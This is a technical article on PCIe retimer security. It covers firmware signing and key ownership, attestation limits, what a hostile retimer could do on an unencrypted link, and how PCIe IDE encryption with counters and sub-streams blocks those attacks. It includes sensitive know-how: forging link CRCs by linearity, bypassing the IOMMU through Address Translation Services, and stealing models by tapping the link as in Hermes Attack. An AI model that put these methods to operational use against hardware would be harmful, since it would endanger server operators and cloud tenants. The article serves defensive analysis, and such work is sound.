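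The chip also needs a safe way to recover if its firmware is damaged, perhaps by a power failure during an update. Kelly and Chhodavdia want recovery firmware to pass the same signature check, since an attacker could otherwise damage the main image and use the recovery process to load their own firmware. Chhodavdia adds that the chip should report the failure clearly. A retimer that stays off looks to the operator like a missing GPU, which is also the symptom of the ordinary signal problem in Dell's notice.

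### Whose key the chip accepts

The holder of the signing key decides what a retimer can run. Chhodavdia describes four arrangements:

- The manufacturer holds the only key, so it can issue fixes quickly, and its customers depend on how well it protects that key.
- The customer holds the key and has to run its own signing system.
- The manufacturer signs the first part of the firmware and the customer signs the rest.
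- Both sign every part, and the chip requires both signatures.

Chhodavdia thinks none of these options is right for everyone. Kelly wants the customer's keys to either replace the manufacturer's or take priority in a chip that requires both signatures. Kelly also says manufacturers must not keep backdoor or recovery keys.

The "customer" here is the company that buys the hardware, which in a cloud is usually the operator, not the tenant renting a confidential virtual machine. If the operator holds the only key, it can sign any retimer firmware, and secure boot will accept it. Kelly's preference therefore protects the operator from the manufacturer but leaves the tenant exposed to the operator. A tenant who distrusts the operator is better off if the manufacturer holds the key or if both have to sign, as long as the manufacturer won't sign harmful firmware at the operator's request.

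Chips also need a way to revoke keys in case someone steals one. Kelly describes chips that revoke a key by permanently changing one bit in memory, so one byte can cancel eight keys. A common design limits the damage further by using the permanent key only to sign a list of other keys, which sign the firmware. The manufacturer can then keep the permanent key offline most of the time.

### What the manufacturers document

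Microchip makes the strongest public commitment. Its April 2026 brochure lists secure boot and "Advanced security using Caliptra 2.0". Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, a block inside a chip that the chip's firmware checks rely on and that can hold the keys that identify the chip. Outsiders can inspect the design but can't easily confirm that Microchip has integrated it correctly. The brochure gives no details of rollback protection, signed configuration or key ownership.

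Broadcom's *PCIe Gen6 and CXL 3.1 Retimer* (2024) lists a "Secured bootloader of firmware from the ROM". This suggests the arrangement Kelly describes, in which unchangeable code makes the first check, but Broadcom doesn't explain what the bootloader verifies. Marvell's brief from the same year lists neither secure boot nor attestation, though the chip may well have both, since a brief of a few pages leaves out a great deal. To find out, a buyer would have to ask for the full datasheet, which manufacturers often provide only under a confidentiality agreement.

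All three are PCIe 6.0 parts. The PT5161L is a generation older, and many servers now in use contain it. Even if every new retimer had thorough secure boot, the older chips would keep whatever protection their ROM gave them, because nobody can update a ROM.

### Attestation and the problem of the side channel

Secure boot protects a genuine retimer from altered firmware, but not against a hostile chip soldered in its place, because that chip won't perform the check. Attestation could help, because a substitute would lack the genuine retimer's private key.

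Components usually prove their identity and report measurements of their firmware using the *Security Protocol and Data Model* (SPDM). The briefs from Broadcom, Marvell and Microchip don't mention SPDM, so the public evidence doesn't show that any of these retimers can attest over it. Microchip's is the most likely to be able to, since Caliptra provides the keys and measurements that attestation needs.

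Manufacturers may see little reason to add attestation to retimers. Chhodavdia recommends secure boot for retimers because their firmware can affect "availability and stability" and because attackers could target their management interfaces, but recommends combining secure boot with attestation mainly for switches and similar chips, which have more firmware and more influence over traffic. This distinction makes sense if a retimer can at worst disrupt a link, but it is less convincing if a compromised or substituted chip could also read and change the data.

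Unlike a GPU, a retimer isn't a PCIe device, so software can't address it over the link. If a retimer supported SPDM, its messages would have to travel over a sideband bus such as SMBus, probably through the BMC. A hostile BMC couldn't forge the retimer's signature, but it could block the exchange or forward the requests to a genuine retimer elsewhere. A valid signed response would prove that a genuine retimer is reachable through the management bus, but not that the GPU's traffic passes through it.

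### No published advisory for a PCIe server retimer

No published security advisory appears to concern the firmware of a PCIe server retimer, so it is unclear whether anyone has broken these protections in practice. The nearest cases involve retimers for laptop and desktop ports. cve.yack.one's *Jhl8040r Thunderbolt 4 Retimer Firmware* links nine known vulnerabilities to an Intel part. Two of them, published in June 2021, could let a logged-in user on the same machine cause a denial of service. At least one of these entries covers more than a dozen Thunderbolt products, so the flaw wasn't specific to the retimer. GCVE's *Jhl8010R Usb Retimer Firmware* links another entry, CVE-2020-12296, to Intel's USB retimer.

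A closer parallel in servers is an advisory from Intel (2025), which warned that a firmware package and a tool for some of its PCIe switches had faulty access control that could let an attacker gain higher privileges. Intel rated the problem medium severity and discontinued the software instead of fixing it. Retimers depend on similar update tools, and a flaw in one of these tools could let an attacker reach the EEPROM even if the retimer itself had no known vulnerability.

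The lack of advisories is only weak evidence that retimer firmware is secure. Outside researchers have little information when the datasheet is confidential, and retimers don't appear in the list of PCIe devices where researchers would normally start. Operators have no public record of which retimer firmware versions fix security problems, so they can't tell from a version number alone whether going back to an older release would be dangerous.

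## What a malicious retimer could do on an unencrypted link

Altered firmware can use only the circuits already on a retimer, whereas a substituted chip can include others. The table ranks the possible harms by how capable the chip must be to cause them.

| Harm | What the chip needs | Bad firmware on an ordinary retimer | Purpose-built chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking or slowing the link | Control of its own transmitters and settings | Yes | Yes |
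| Observing traffic | A tap on the data, storage and a way to send the data out | Perhaps short samples | Yes, within the limits of its storage |
| Altering packets | Circuits that change a packet and its error checks at full speed | Unlikely | Yes |
| Inventing packets | Circuits that insert packets and keep both ends' counters consistent | Very unlikely, unless the chip has an undocumented test function | Yes |

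The firmware column is based on the specification and product briefs. A full datasheet or lab examination of a particular chip could change its entries.

### Breaking or slowing the link

Any retimer's firmware can probably stop the link, for example by choosing unusable equalization settings. It can also slow the link by removing every speed except the lowest, 2.5 GT/s, from the list the two ends exchange during training. A sixteen-lane link would then carry 4 billion bytes a second in each direction, 1/32 of its rate at 64 GT/s.

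Injected errors have a milder effect, because retransmission keeps the data correct and only slows the link somewhat. An operator would probably suspect a bad connector, since retimers cause similar faults without an attacker, as happened in Dell's eight-GPU server.

In *PCIe Device Attacks* (2021), Intel researchers Khattri, Kodalapura and Nguyen demonstrated a more lasting failure on a PCIe switch. They changed the identification numbers in the switch's EEPROM to a value that PCI-SIG defines as invalid. The switch and every device behind it disappeared from the server's list of devices, and software couldn't bring them back. A retimer has no such numbers, but bad settings in its EEPROM could also keep a GPU offline until someone rewrote them.

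A link that fails suddenly might stop the whole server, depending on how the server handles the error. Khattri and colleagues showed that a virtual machine could stop a server by misusing its share of a PCIe device to trigger fatal errors.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's GPUs, notes that the confidential computing protections in the processor and the GPU cover the secrecy and integrity of data but not the availability of the system.

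### Observing traffic

An eavesdropper on an unencrypted link can copy an entire neural network, as Zhu, Cheng and colleagues showed in *Hermes Attack* (2020). In their scenario, a company sells devices containing its private AI model, and a customer wants to copy the model to avoid the yearly licence fee. The processor and GPU are each well protected, but the customer has the hardware and can attach equipment to the PCIe link between them.

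Zhu and colleagues used a commercial protocol analyzer, the Teledyne LeCroy Summit T3-16, on a PCIe 3.0 link. They first ran known models to learn the undocumented format of NVIDIA's GPU commands and to match each GPU program to a type of network layer. Then they recorded the traffic while the victim model classified a single image. Only 1 to 2% of the packets were useful, and many arrived out of order. After sorting and filtering them, they recovered the model's layers, settings and weights.

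The experiments covered three models on three NVIDIA GPUs: the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. Every copied model was exactly as accurate as its original on 10,000 test images.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Accuracy of original and copies | Time to rebuild |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8 | 544,522 | 98.25% | 5–11 minutes |
| VGG16 | 60 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 11–17 minutes |
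| ResNet-20 | 72 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 6–10 minutes |

These models are tiny by current standards, and storage was already a problem. The analyzer had 8 GB of memory, 4 GB for each direction. Recording a larger version of VGG16, about 500 MB, would have slightly exceeded that because other data crosses the link with the model. A language model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is 140 GB. If a server splits it across eight GPUs, each GPU's link carries about 17.5 GB of weights, and an eavesdropper on one link gets only an eighth of the model. Zhu and colleagues suggest using an analyzer with 64 GB of memory or combining several partial recordings, but tried neither.

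A retimer is in the same position on the link as the analyzer but has far less room for memory. On an ordinary retimer, malicious firmware would have to capture traffic with the built-in logic analyzer, which may not be able to record packet contents. If the built-in analyzer could store 1 MB, a sixteen-lane link at 64 GT/s would fill it in 8 microseconds. The chip's processor couldn't sort through the traffic as it passed, and may not have access to it. Parade Technologies, for instance, says the processor in its PCIe 5.0 retimer is for monitoring the link's status.

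The data also has to leave the chip. A retimer has no network connection, but it has a management bus, which Astera Labs' *Aries Smart Retimer Family Product Brief* (2025) lists as I2C or the newer, faster I3C. I2C typically runs at up to one megabit a second, or 125 kB a second, about a millionth of the link's rate. The BMC is usually at the other end of the bus, so the attacker would need to control it or have another connection to the bus. An attacker who installed the firmware through the BMC may already have that control.

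These limits protect large models much better than small secrets. A 1,000-token prompt, sent as four-byte numbers, takes up 4 kB. Even this slow bus could carry about 30 such prompts a second, and an encryption key is smaller still. The hard part for malicious firmware would be starting to record at the right moment. A purpose-built chip could filter the traffic and keep only the packets of interest.

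### Altering packets

An attacker can recompute the link CRC, which uses no key, and doesn't even need to know the original packet to do so. Let r(m) be the CRC's remainder for a packet m, and let d be the pattern of bits that the attacker wants to flip. Because the CRC is linear,

r(m ⊕ d) = r(m) ⊕ r(d)

where ⊕ flips every bit of the first term that is set in the second. The fixed inversions in the real calculation cancel out. The attacker therefore only has to flip the bits r(d) in the CRC, whatever the rest of the packet contains.

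PCIe 6.0's error correction is linear too, so the same method works for its redundant bytes. If the chip left them unchanged, the receiver might treat a one-byte change as noise and repair it. A larger change without a matching CRC would lead to a retransmission. If the chip updates both the CRC and the error-correction bytes, the receiver sees no error.

Delay isn't much of an obstacle to a purpose-built chip. A 256-byte flit takes 2 nanoseconds to pass on a sixteen-lane link at 64 GT/s, and its CRC and error-correction bytes come at the end, so the chip can compute them while the data goes by. One genuine PCIe 4.0 retimer, Parade Technologies' *PS8926*, typically adds 2 nanoseconds in its bit-level mode. A hostile chip could take ten times as long and still stay well within the 64 nanoseconds that the PCIe 4.0 specification allows. Only someone who measured the delay and knew the genuine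 part's value would notice the difference.

The fixed data path is the main obstacle for malicious firmware. To make a useful change with an error injector like the one in Microchip's retimer, the firmware would have to alter chosen bits in a chosen packet and then the matching bits in the CRC. Microchip's brief doesn't describe how precisely firmware can aim the injector. An ordinary error injector doesn't need that precision, since its purpose is to make the CRC fail.

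A malicious retimer could alter GPU programs, since Zhu and colleagues found that these cross the PCIe link on their way to the GPU. Changing one instruction can be enough to ruin a model's output. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) altered a single branch instruction in an NVIDIA mathematics library, and models that had been up to 80% accurate fell to 0%. They made the change in GPU memory by disturbing the memory chips, without touching the link.

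The order of packets also matters. A device often writes data to memory and then sets a flag to show that the data is ready. Ying describes attacks in which the flag overtakes the data, so the receiver accepts old contents as new. To do this, a chip would have to hold back one packet while another passed and swap their sequence numbers.

### Inventing packets

Inserting a packet is harder to hide than changing one. The two ends number their packets, so the retimer would have to renumber every packet after the inserted one and translate each acknowledgement back to the original numbering. PCIe also limits how much data a sender may have in progress, and the retimer would have to keep the two ends' counts consistent. It would be performing many of the functions of a switch while remaining invisible to software.

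Speed is less important, because a few packets may be enough to read or overwrite a particular piece of memory. Some other attacks need many packets in quick succession. *Thunderhammer* (Dumitru, Kennell et al., 2025) used a PCIe board with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The board sent a packet about every 117 nanoseconds when software on another computer controlled it, and could send one about every 17 nanoseconds when the FPGA handled the repetition. The slower rate was enough for the attack on older DDR3 memory, but not on DDR4.

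A retimer's slow microcontroller could therefore prepare a packet in advance, but the chip would need a circuit to insert it into live traffic. According to the specification's *Retimers* chapter, a retimer in execution mode can replace the incoming stream with its own output, but only with training and test patterns. The public product briefs don't describe a function that inserts arbitrary packets.

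Such functions exist in related chips. Khattri and colleagues found a packet generator, intended for debugging, in a commercial PCIe switch. Host software could use it to send custom packets to other parts of the server, and the hardware had no way to disable it. A generator is easier to add to a switch than to a retimer, because a switch already has the layers that build packets. But this switch shipped with a powerful test function left accessible, and outsiders can't rule out the same in a retimer whose datasheet is confidential.

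### What the IOMMU stops

If the retimer forges a read or write to the host's memory, the request normally has to pass through the *input-output memory management unit* (IOMMU), which sits between the devices and the memory. For each device, the IOMMU keeps a table of the memory pages that the device may use, and it blocks access to any others. Without it, a device could read or overwrite all of the host's memory.

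The IOMMU identifies a device by the sender's number in the packet header. A retimer has no number of its own, so any packets it forged would carry the GPU's number, and the IOMMU would give them the GPU's permissions. Khattri and colleagues recommend a setting called source validation, which makes a port reject packets whose number doesn't belong to a device below it. This would restrict a retimer on a link with a single GPU to that GPU's number, but a retimer between a switch and the processor could still use the number of any device behind the switch.

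Address Translation Services, a performance feature, can undo this protection completely. It lets a device look up a memory address in advance and mark its later requests as already translated. According to *iommu/vt-d* (2018), a proposed change to Linux, a device could bypass the IOMMU just by setting that mark. The change turned the feature off for devices that Linux considers untrusted. According to *ProTIP* (Daubignard and Perez, 2017), careful settings in the switches and the root complex can also prevent the bypass.

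Other traffic never reaches the IOMMU. Two devices below the same switch can exchange data directly through it, unless the switch's access controls redirect the packets. The IOMMU also doesn't authenticate management messages. Khattri and colleagues point out that some management commands travel over PCIe in a protocol with no security of its own, so a device that can forge packets might send commands with the BMC's authority.

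Even a correctly configured IOMMU has to let the GPU use some memory, and the host's software may trust what it finds there. *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, 2019) describes a fake network card that exploited this. The IOMMU controls access to memory in pages of at least 4 KiB, so a page that the card needed could also contain unrelated private data. Operating systems also sometimes left a page open after the card had finished with it. Within seconds of being connected, the card could bypass the protection on vulnerable macOS, FreeBSD and Linux machines. Apple, Microsoft and Intel have since issued updates that address part of the problem.

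Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in NVIDIA's GPU driver and reported it to the company in November 2025. They used an ordinary user's program to take control of the memory on an RTX A6000, then made the GPU overwrite driver data that the IOMMU allowed it to write. Because the driver trusted that data, they gained full control of the host with the IOMMU on. The first stage required error correction to be off in the GPU's memory, but a chip on the link wouldn't need that stage. The chip might not need to invent packets either, because it could change the GPU's genuine writes to the same driver data. If so, a chip that can only alter packets may be nearly as dangerous to the host as one that can invent them.

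Dumitru and colleagues' attack avoids the IOMMU's checks in another way. Their board repeatedly accessed certain rows of memory until bits flipped in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. In principle, a device could do this using only memory it is allowed to access. The researchers flipped bits in DDR3 and DDR4 memory, mostly in desktop computers, so their results don't show that the attack works on current AI servers, which generally use DDR5 with error correction.

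The IOMMU does nothing about eavesdropping or changes to permitted traffic, because the packets involved are ones that it should let through.

### Two assessments of the threat

Ying, at Cadence, lists rogue retimers among the devices that could inject, delete, reorder or modify packets. Chhodavdia, at Astera Labs, is mainly concerned with availability and management interfaces. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Cadence sells tools for testing IDE designs and Astera Labs sells retimers.

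Ying and Chhodavdia disagree less than it seems, because Ying describes an attacking device and Chhodavdia a genuine product with firmware that needs protection. For a genuine retimer, Chhodavdia's assessment fits the public evidence better, though an attacker might also be able to capture short samples of traffic. A substituted chip could do everything on Ying's list. Chhodavdia also takes availability seriously. A server contains many such chips, so even a small risk in each one adds up, and an attacker's changes to a chip's firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system.

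There is no known public case of a malicious PCIe retimer. The site cve.yack.one lists vulnerabilities in Intel's Thunderbolt retimer, but no attacks. The closest precedent may be Thunderspy, a 2020 attack that Lin and colleagues mention. An attacker with physical access could rewrite a Thunderbolt controller's firmware, because the controller didn't verify it, and then access the host's memory. Like a retimer, a Thunderbolt controller carries PCIe traffic, but it has far more control over packets.

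The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack, particularly for eavesdropping. A retimer that only copied data would forward every packet unchanged, so neither the processor nor the GPU would report an error.

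## How IDE encrypts and authenticates packets

With IDE on, a retimer can still copy every packet that passes through it, but the data in the copy is encrypted. If the retimer changes a packet, the packet fails a check that only someone with the key can recompute. Like Ying, Manocha (2025), in *Overcoming Verification Hurdles in IDE and TDISP Systems*, lists malicious retimers among the threats that IDE addresses. (Manocha works for Synopsys, which sells IDE designs to chipmakers.)

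### From a change notice to PCIe 7.0

PCI-SIG introduced IDE through an engineering change notice, which amends a specification already in force. Neustadter (2022), in *Protecting Data over PCIe & CXL in Cloud Computing*, dates IDE's addition to PCIe 5.0 to late 2020 and to PCIe 6.0 to early 2022. Synopsys elsewhere dates the original notice to late 2021. The earlier date fits better, because Intel engineers Makaram and Harriman (2021) were already teaching the notice's contents in a September 2021 webinar, *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)*.

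IDE has changed several times since then. PCIe 6.0 added an option to encrypt part of the packet header. The notice that introduced TDISP also changed some details of IDE, so Synopsys advises designers to recheck older implementations. PCIe 7.0 keeps IDE, and Synopsys sells a version for 128 GT/s links. In December 2025, CERT/CC announced a correction to the packet-ordering rules, due in versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the specification. Makers of PCIe 5.0 hardware can also apply it.

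### One write on its way out of the GPU

Suppose a GPU writes 256 bytes to the server's main memory. Its transaction layer builds a TLP with a 16-byte header and 256 bytes of data. Before the data link layer gets the packet, the GPU's IDE circuits do four things:

1. They work out which *stream* the packet belongs to. A stream is a protected connection between two ports, with its own keys.
2. They put a four-byte prefix in front of the header. According to Goncalves (2023), in *Introducing PCIe's Integrity and Data Encryption Feature (IDE)*, the prefix starts with the byte 0x92 and contains the number of the stream and a "K bit", which shows which of two sets of keys the sender used.
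3. They encrypt the data.
4. They compute an authentication code from the prefix, the header and the encrypted data, and attach it to the end.

The data link layer treats the result as an ordinary packet and adds its own sequence number and link CRC. On a PCIe 5.0 link, the packet then looks like this:

| Part | Bytes | Encrypted | Authenticated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start marker and sequence number | 4 | No | No |
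| IDE prefix | 4 | No | Yes |
| Header | 16 | No | Yes |
| Data | 256 | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintext CRC (optional) | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Authentication code | 12 | No | It is the check itself |
| Link CRC | 4 | No | No |

The header stays readable because switches need the address to forward the packet, so a retimer can read it too. An option in PCIe 6.0 encrypts part of the header. Chhabriya (2024), in *Partial Header Encryption in Integrity and Data Encryption for PCIe*, lists four settings, which encrypt the address from bit 2 up to bit 17, 25, 33 or 41. Each setting also encrypts the fields that mark which bytes to read or write, if the packet has them. The upper address bits stay unencrypted so that switches can still route the packet.

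The plaintext CRC protects against faults in the encryption circuits. Without it, the receiver would accept data that the sender's circuit had encrypted incorrectly, because the authentication code, which the sender computes from the encrypted data, would still be valid. The sender computes the CRC from the original data and encrypts both together. After decryption, the receiver can use the CRC to check whether the data matches the original.

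### What AES-GCM does

IDE encrypts and authenticates packets with AES-GCM, a standard method that also protects much of the traffic on the web. IDE uses a 256-bit key and a 96-bit authentication code.

AES is a cipher that turns any 16-byte block into another in a way that depends on a key K. GCM doesn't apply it to the data directly. It encrypts a series of numbers instead, and combines the results with the data:

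cᵢ = pᵢ ⊕ E_K(IV ‖ i + 1)

Here pᵢ is the i-th 16-byte block of the data and cᵢ is its encrypted form. E_K is AES encryption with the key K, IV is a 96-bit *initialization value* that differs for every packet, and ‖ joins two values into one block. The GPU's write has 16 blocks of data. The receiver computes the same E_K values and applies them again to restore pᵢ.

Encryption of this kind hides the data but doesn't prevent changes to it. If a retimer flips one bit of cᵢ, the receiver decrypts it to pᵢ with the same bit flipped. An attacker who knew the position of a branch instruction in a GPU program could therefore alter the instruction without being able to read the rest.

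The authentication code closes this gap. GCM divides everything it has to authenticate into 16-byte blocks x₁ to xₙ. For the GPU's write without the optional parts, n is 19, with two blocks for the prefix and header, 16 for the encrypted data and one that records the lengths. GCM then computes

G = x₁·Hⁿ ⊕ x₂·Hⁿ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ·H

and the code is the first 96 bits of G ⊕ E_K(IV ‖ 1). The multiplication follows special rules that keep every result 128 bits long. H is a secret number, which both ends get by encrypting a block of zeros with K.

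This formula resembles a CRC in that changing block xⱼ by d changes G by d·Hⁿ⁺¹⁻ʲ, whatever the rest of the packet contains. An attacker could calculate the matching change to the link CRC because its polynomial is public, but calculating the change to G requires H, which is secret. Even with the best choice of change, an attacker without the key has at most a 19/2⁹⁶ chance, or about one in 4 × 10²⁷, of getting an altered 19-block packet past the check.

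### A counter that never crosses the link

AES-GCM is only secure if the sender never uses the same IV twice with the same key. If two packets shared a key and IV, an eavesdropper could XOR their ciphertexts to get c ⊕ c′ = p ⊕ p′, the XOR of the two plaintexts. The eavesdropper could also use the packets' authentication codes to work out H and then forge packets.

A counter prevents this. Makaram and Harriman give the layout of the IV for the memory traffic of CXL, which has its own variant of IDE:

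| Bits of the IV | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| 95 to 92 | Number of the sub-stream |
| 91 to 64 | Zeros |
| 63 to 0 | A counter that goes up by one for each authentication code |

PCIe probably uses the same layout. *IDE_KM*, CHIPS Alliance's documentation for an open-source implementation of IDE's key management, shows that each PCIe key comes with a 64-bit starting value and a separate four-bit sub-stream number. At a billion packets a second, a 64-bit counter would take 585 years to run out.

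In CXL's variant, the sender doesn't transmit the IV, and PCIe's four-byte prefix has no room for it, so each end keeps its own count. If the two counts differ, the receiver computes a different authentication code and rejects the packet. If an attacker replays an old packet, the receiver rejects it too, because the receiver's counter has moved on.

Ordinary transmission errors don't affect the count. The data link layer stores each packet after encryption, so when the receiver requests a damaged packet again, it gets the same bits. Only the copy that passes the link CRC reaches the receiver's IDE circuits. Because the resent bits are the same, it is also pointless for a retimer to force retransmissions to try to learn about the key, an attack that Synopsys says the designers considered.

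### Separate sub-streams for writes, reads and replies

PCIe divides packets into three types. *Posted requests*, mainly memory writes, get no reply. *Non-posted requests*, such as reads, get replies called *completions*.

PCIe sometimes lets a switch send one type of packet ahead of another. For example, a write has to be able to pass a read that is stuck in a queue, or traffic could lock up. If IDE used a single counter for all packets, the receiver would apply the wrong count to a packet that had overtaken another, and reject it.

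IDE therefore gives each type its own sub-stream in each direction. Each sub-stream has its own keys, according to SemiWiki's summary of a Siemens white paper. Packets of the same type then have to arrive in the order the sender encrypted them, while packets of different types can pass each other. An Intel patent, *Securing platform link with encryption*, describes the same idea, with a separate key and counter for each type of message.

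PCIe doesn't allow a read to overtake an earlier write, because the read might then return old data. But IDE counts reads and writes separately, so a retimer could hold back the write and let the read pass without disturbing either counter. Without a further check, IDE would not detect the reordering.

To catch this, IDE also counts posted requests across sub-streams. An Intel patent application, *Secure Stream Protocol For Serial Interconnect*, describes a value that gives the number of posted requests sent since the last non-posted request or completion. The receiver subtracts this value from its own count of the posted requests that have arrived. If a GPU sends three writes and then a read marked 3, but only two writes have arrived when the read does, the result is −1, so a write must be late or missing. *Verification of Integrity and Data Encryption(IDE) for PCIe Devices* (Soni, 2021)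 calls this an underflow and lists it among the errors that end protection on the stream.

The check detects reordering in only one direction. If a write overtakes an earlier read, the receiver's count is higher than the sender's value, and the receiver accepts both packets because PCIe allows that order.

### Changing keys while traffic flows

The secrecy of AES-GCM weakens slowly as a key encrypts more data. After σ blocks, the standard upper bound on an attacker's chance of telling the encrypted data from random noise is about σ²/2¹²⁹. A sixteen-lane link at 64 GT/s can carry 8 billion blocks a second in each direction. If the link ran at full speed with one key for a year, the bound would reach about one in 10,000. With a new key every day, the bound for each key would stay below one in a billion.

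IDE can change keys without interrupting traffic because each port stores two sets of keys. While the sender uses one set, the key-management software loads the other at both ends. The sender then flips the K bit in the prefix, and the receiver switches to the new key when it detects the change. According to Manocha, the switch affects only the sub-stream in which the K bit flipped. Goncalves adds that the old set becomes invalid after the switch, so the software has to load it again before the next change.

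Each port needs 12 keys for one stream, one for each combination of three sub-streams, two directions and two key sets. The keys arrive over an SPDM session between the host and the device.

A retimer could flip the K bit, but the receiver would then choose the wrong key and the packet would fail the integrity check.

### What the receiver does

When the GPU's write reaches the root port, the data link layer first checks the link CRC and the sequence number. The IDE circuits then confirm that the packet belongs to a configured stream, and check the authentication code and, if the sender included one, the plaintext CRC. If everything matches, they remove the prefix and the code and pass an ordinary TLP to the transaction layer, so the encryption is invisible to the server's software.

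Failing any of these checks has much more serious consequences than a bad link CRC. The receiver discards the packet and doesn't request it again. The stream moves from the *secure* to the *insecure* state, and Soni says that its key and IV become invalid. An attacker guessing an authentication code therefore gets only one attempt before the two ends need new keys.

Sources differ on how a stream recovers. Soni says that the two ends set up new keys and enable IDE again. Sridevi, K V and Mehta say in *Guardians of the Chip* that it takes a reset. Makaram and Harriman also say that a link reset is required, but for CXL's memory traffic, where the receiver drops all further protected traffic until the reset. New keys are probably enough for a PCIe stream, since Soni writes only about PCIe, while Sridevi and colleagues cover both standards.

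Noise on the wires will almost never cause such a failure, because the link CRC catches the errors first. By Das Sharma's figures, noise would get past the CRC on a sixteen-lane PCIe 6.0 link about once in 250 million years, or about once in 250 years across a million such links.

A failure in practice therefore means an attack, a defective chip or a mistake in the design. The specification allows flits to contain both protected and unprotected packets, and Sridevi and colleagues at Cadence found problems with such flits when they tested IDE designs. They also warn that a receiver could discard a bad packet without updating the record of how much data the sender may have in progress, which could stall the link. An operator who saw a single IDE failure on new hardware might reasonably suspect a bug before suspecting the retimer.

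### A hostile retimer and four packets

Suppose a purpose-built retimer can do everything described for an unencrypted link, including recomputing the link CRC and renumbering packets. The GPU sends three writes with the counter values 7, 8 and 9. W7 and W8 contain data, and W9 sets a flag to show that the data is ready. The GPU then sends a read, R, marked with the number 3. The GPU doesn't group packets, so each one has its own authentication code.

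| What the retimer does | What happens at the root port | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips a bit in W8 and leaves the link CRC alone | The link CRC doesn't match | The GPU sends W8 again, and IDE never sees the damaged copy |
| Flips a bit in W8 and corrects the link CRC | The authentication code doesn't match | The stream fails |
| Drops W8 and renumbers W9 | The root port checks W9 with the counter at 8 | The stream fails when W9 arrives |
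| Sends W7 again after W8 | The root port checks the old packet with the counter at 9 | The stream fails |
| Swaps W8 and W9, so that the flag arrives before the data | The root port checks W9 with the counter at 8 | The stream fails before the flag takes effect |
| Lets R overtake W9 | R's number is 3, but only two writes have arrived | The stream fails |

IDE is meant to work this way, but its specification had gaps. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025) warns that a receiver might not notice if some encrypted packets were replayed or reordered, so versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the specification include a correction.

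In most rows, the attack leaves the link without a working stream. Makaram and Harriman exclude denial of service from the threats that IDE covers, so a retimer can still stop traffic at any time.

If the retimer drops W9, the root port detects the loss only when the next write, read or completion arrives from the GPU. The GPU doesn't detect the loss, because a write gets no reply and the retimer has forged the link-level acknowledgement. Until that next packet arrives, the flag stays unset, and the server's software may go on waiting for data that is already in memory.

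To insert or change a packet, the retimer would have to guess a valid authentication code. The code also protects the sender's ID number in the packet header. On an unencrypted link, a retimer can forge this number to get the GPU's memory permissions. *ACAI* (2023), a design for using accelerators with Arm's confidential computing technology, relies on IDE to prevent this forgery.

The retimer could leave out the IDE prefix and send an ordinary packet, which has no authentication code to check. According to Goncalves, a port has registers that define memory ranges in which it requires encrypted packets. Unprotected packets may be legitimate outside those ranges, so the harm they could do depends on what the host lets them reach. TDISP sets rules on that access for confidential virtual machines.

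### The cost in bandwidth

IDE adds 16 bytes to the GPU's write, four for the prefix and 12 for the authentication code. The write uses a 64-bit address, so its header is 16 bytes, according to Intel's guide to a PCIe interface for its programmable chips. With 256 bytes of data and 8 bytes for the start marker, sequence number and link CRC, the packet takes up 280 bytes without IDE and 296 with it.

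The code makes up most of the extra bytes, and IDE can reduce this overhead by *aggregation*, in which several packets share one code. The last packet in the group carries the code, and another flag in the prefix, the M bit, shows whether a packet has one attached. Manocha says that all packets in a group must belong to the same sub-stream, but that the sender may transmit other packets between them. A read, for example, doesn't have to wait until a group of writes is complete.

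The table shows the effect on a sixteen-lane PCIe 5.0 link, which can carry about 63 billion bytes a second in each direction. The figures are for a continuous series of 256-byte writes and exclude acknowledgements and the optional plaintext CRC.

| Setting | Bytes added per write | Bytes per write | Data rate (GB/s) | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No IDE | 0 | 280 | 57.6 | |
| IDE, one code per packet | 16 | 296 | 54.5 | 5.4% |
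| IDE, one code per 2 packets | 10 | 290 | 55.6 | 3.4% |
| IDE, one code per 4 packets | 7 | 287 | 56.2 | 2.4% |
| IDE, one code per 8 packets | 5.5 | 285.5 | 56.5 | 1.9% |

IDE adds proportionally more overhead to small packets. A four-byte write to a 32-bit address takes up 24 bytes on the link without IDE and 40 with it, so a link that carried only these writes would lose 40% of its capacity. The loss for a GPU that moves large blocks of data is much closer to the table's figures.

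Grouping also delays authentication, because the receiver can't check any packet in a group until the code arrives. In a group of eight writes on a busy link, the code arrives about 32 nanoseconds after the end of the first write. The receiver can either hold the earlier packets until then or use them before verifying them.

CXL's variant of IDE for memory traffic lets designers choose between two modes, which Makaram and Harriman describe. In *containment mode*, five flits share an authentication code, and the receiver releases nothing until it has checked them. In *skid mode*, 128 flits share a code, and the receiver passes the data on immediately. Skid mode saves time and bandwidth, but a retimer's changes could take effect before the receiver detects them. Makaram and Harriman say designers have to assess this trade-off for the whole system.

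### Link IDE and Selective IDE

In the example so far, the GPU is connected directly to the root port. If there is a switch between them, IDE offers two options for where encryption begins and ends.

*Link IDE* protects traffic between two directly connected ports. With a switch in the path, the GPU's write needs two streams, one from the GPU to the switch and one from the switch to the root port. The switch decrypts the packet and encrypts it again with another key. In between, it holds the data in readable form and could change it before computing a valid new authentication code. The customer therefore has to trust the switch. Makaram and Harriman include it in the trusted computing base, together with the IDE circuits at both ends and whatever sets up the keys.

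*Selective IDE* protects traffic between two chosen ports, and any switches in between forward the packets unchanged. *PCI/IDE*, a proposed addition to Linux, sets up each Selective IDE stream only at the endpoint and the root port. A switch reads the header to route the packet, but it has no key for the data. If it changed, dropped or replayed a packet, the root port would respond as it does to a hostile retimer.

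| Chip in the path | Link IDE | Selective IDE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU | Shares keys with the switch | Shares keys with the root port |
| Switch | Has keys for both links and can read and change the data | Has no keys |
| Root port | Shares keys with the switch | Shares keys with the GPU |
| Any retimer | Has no keys | Has no keys |

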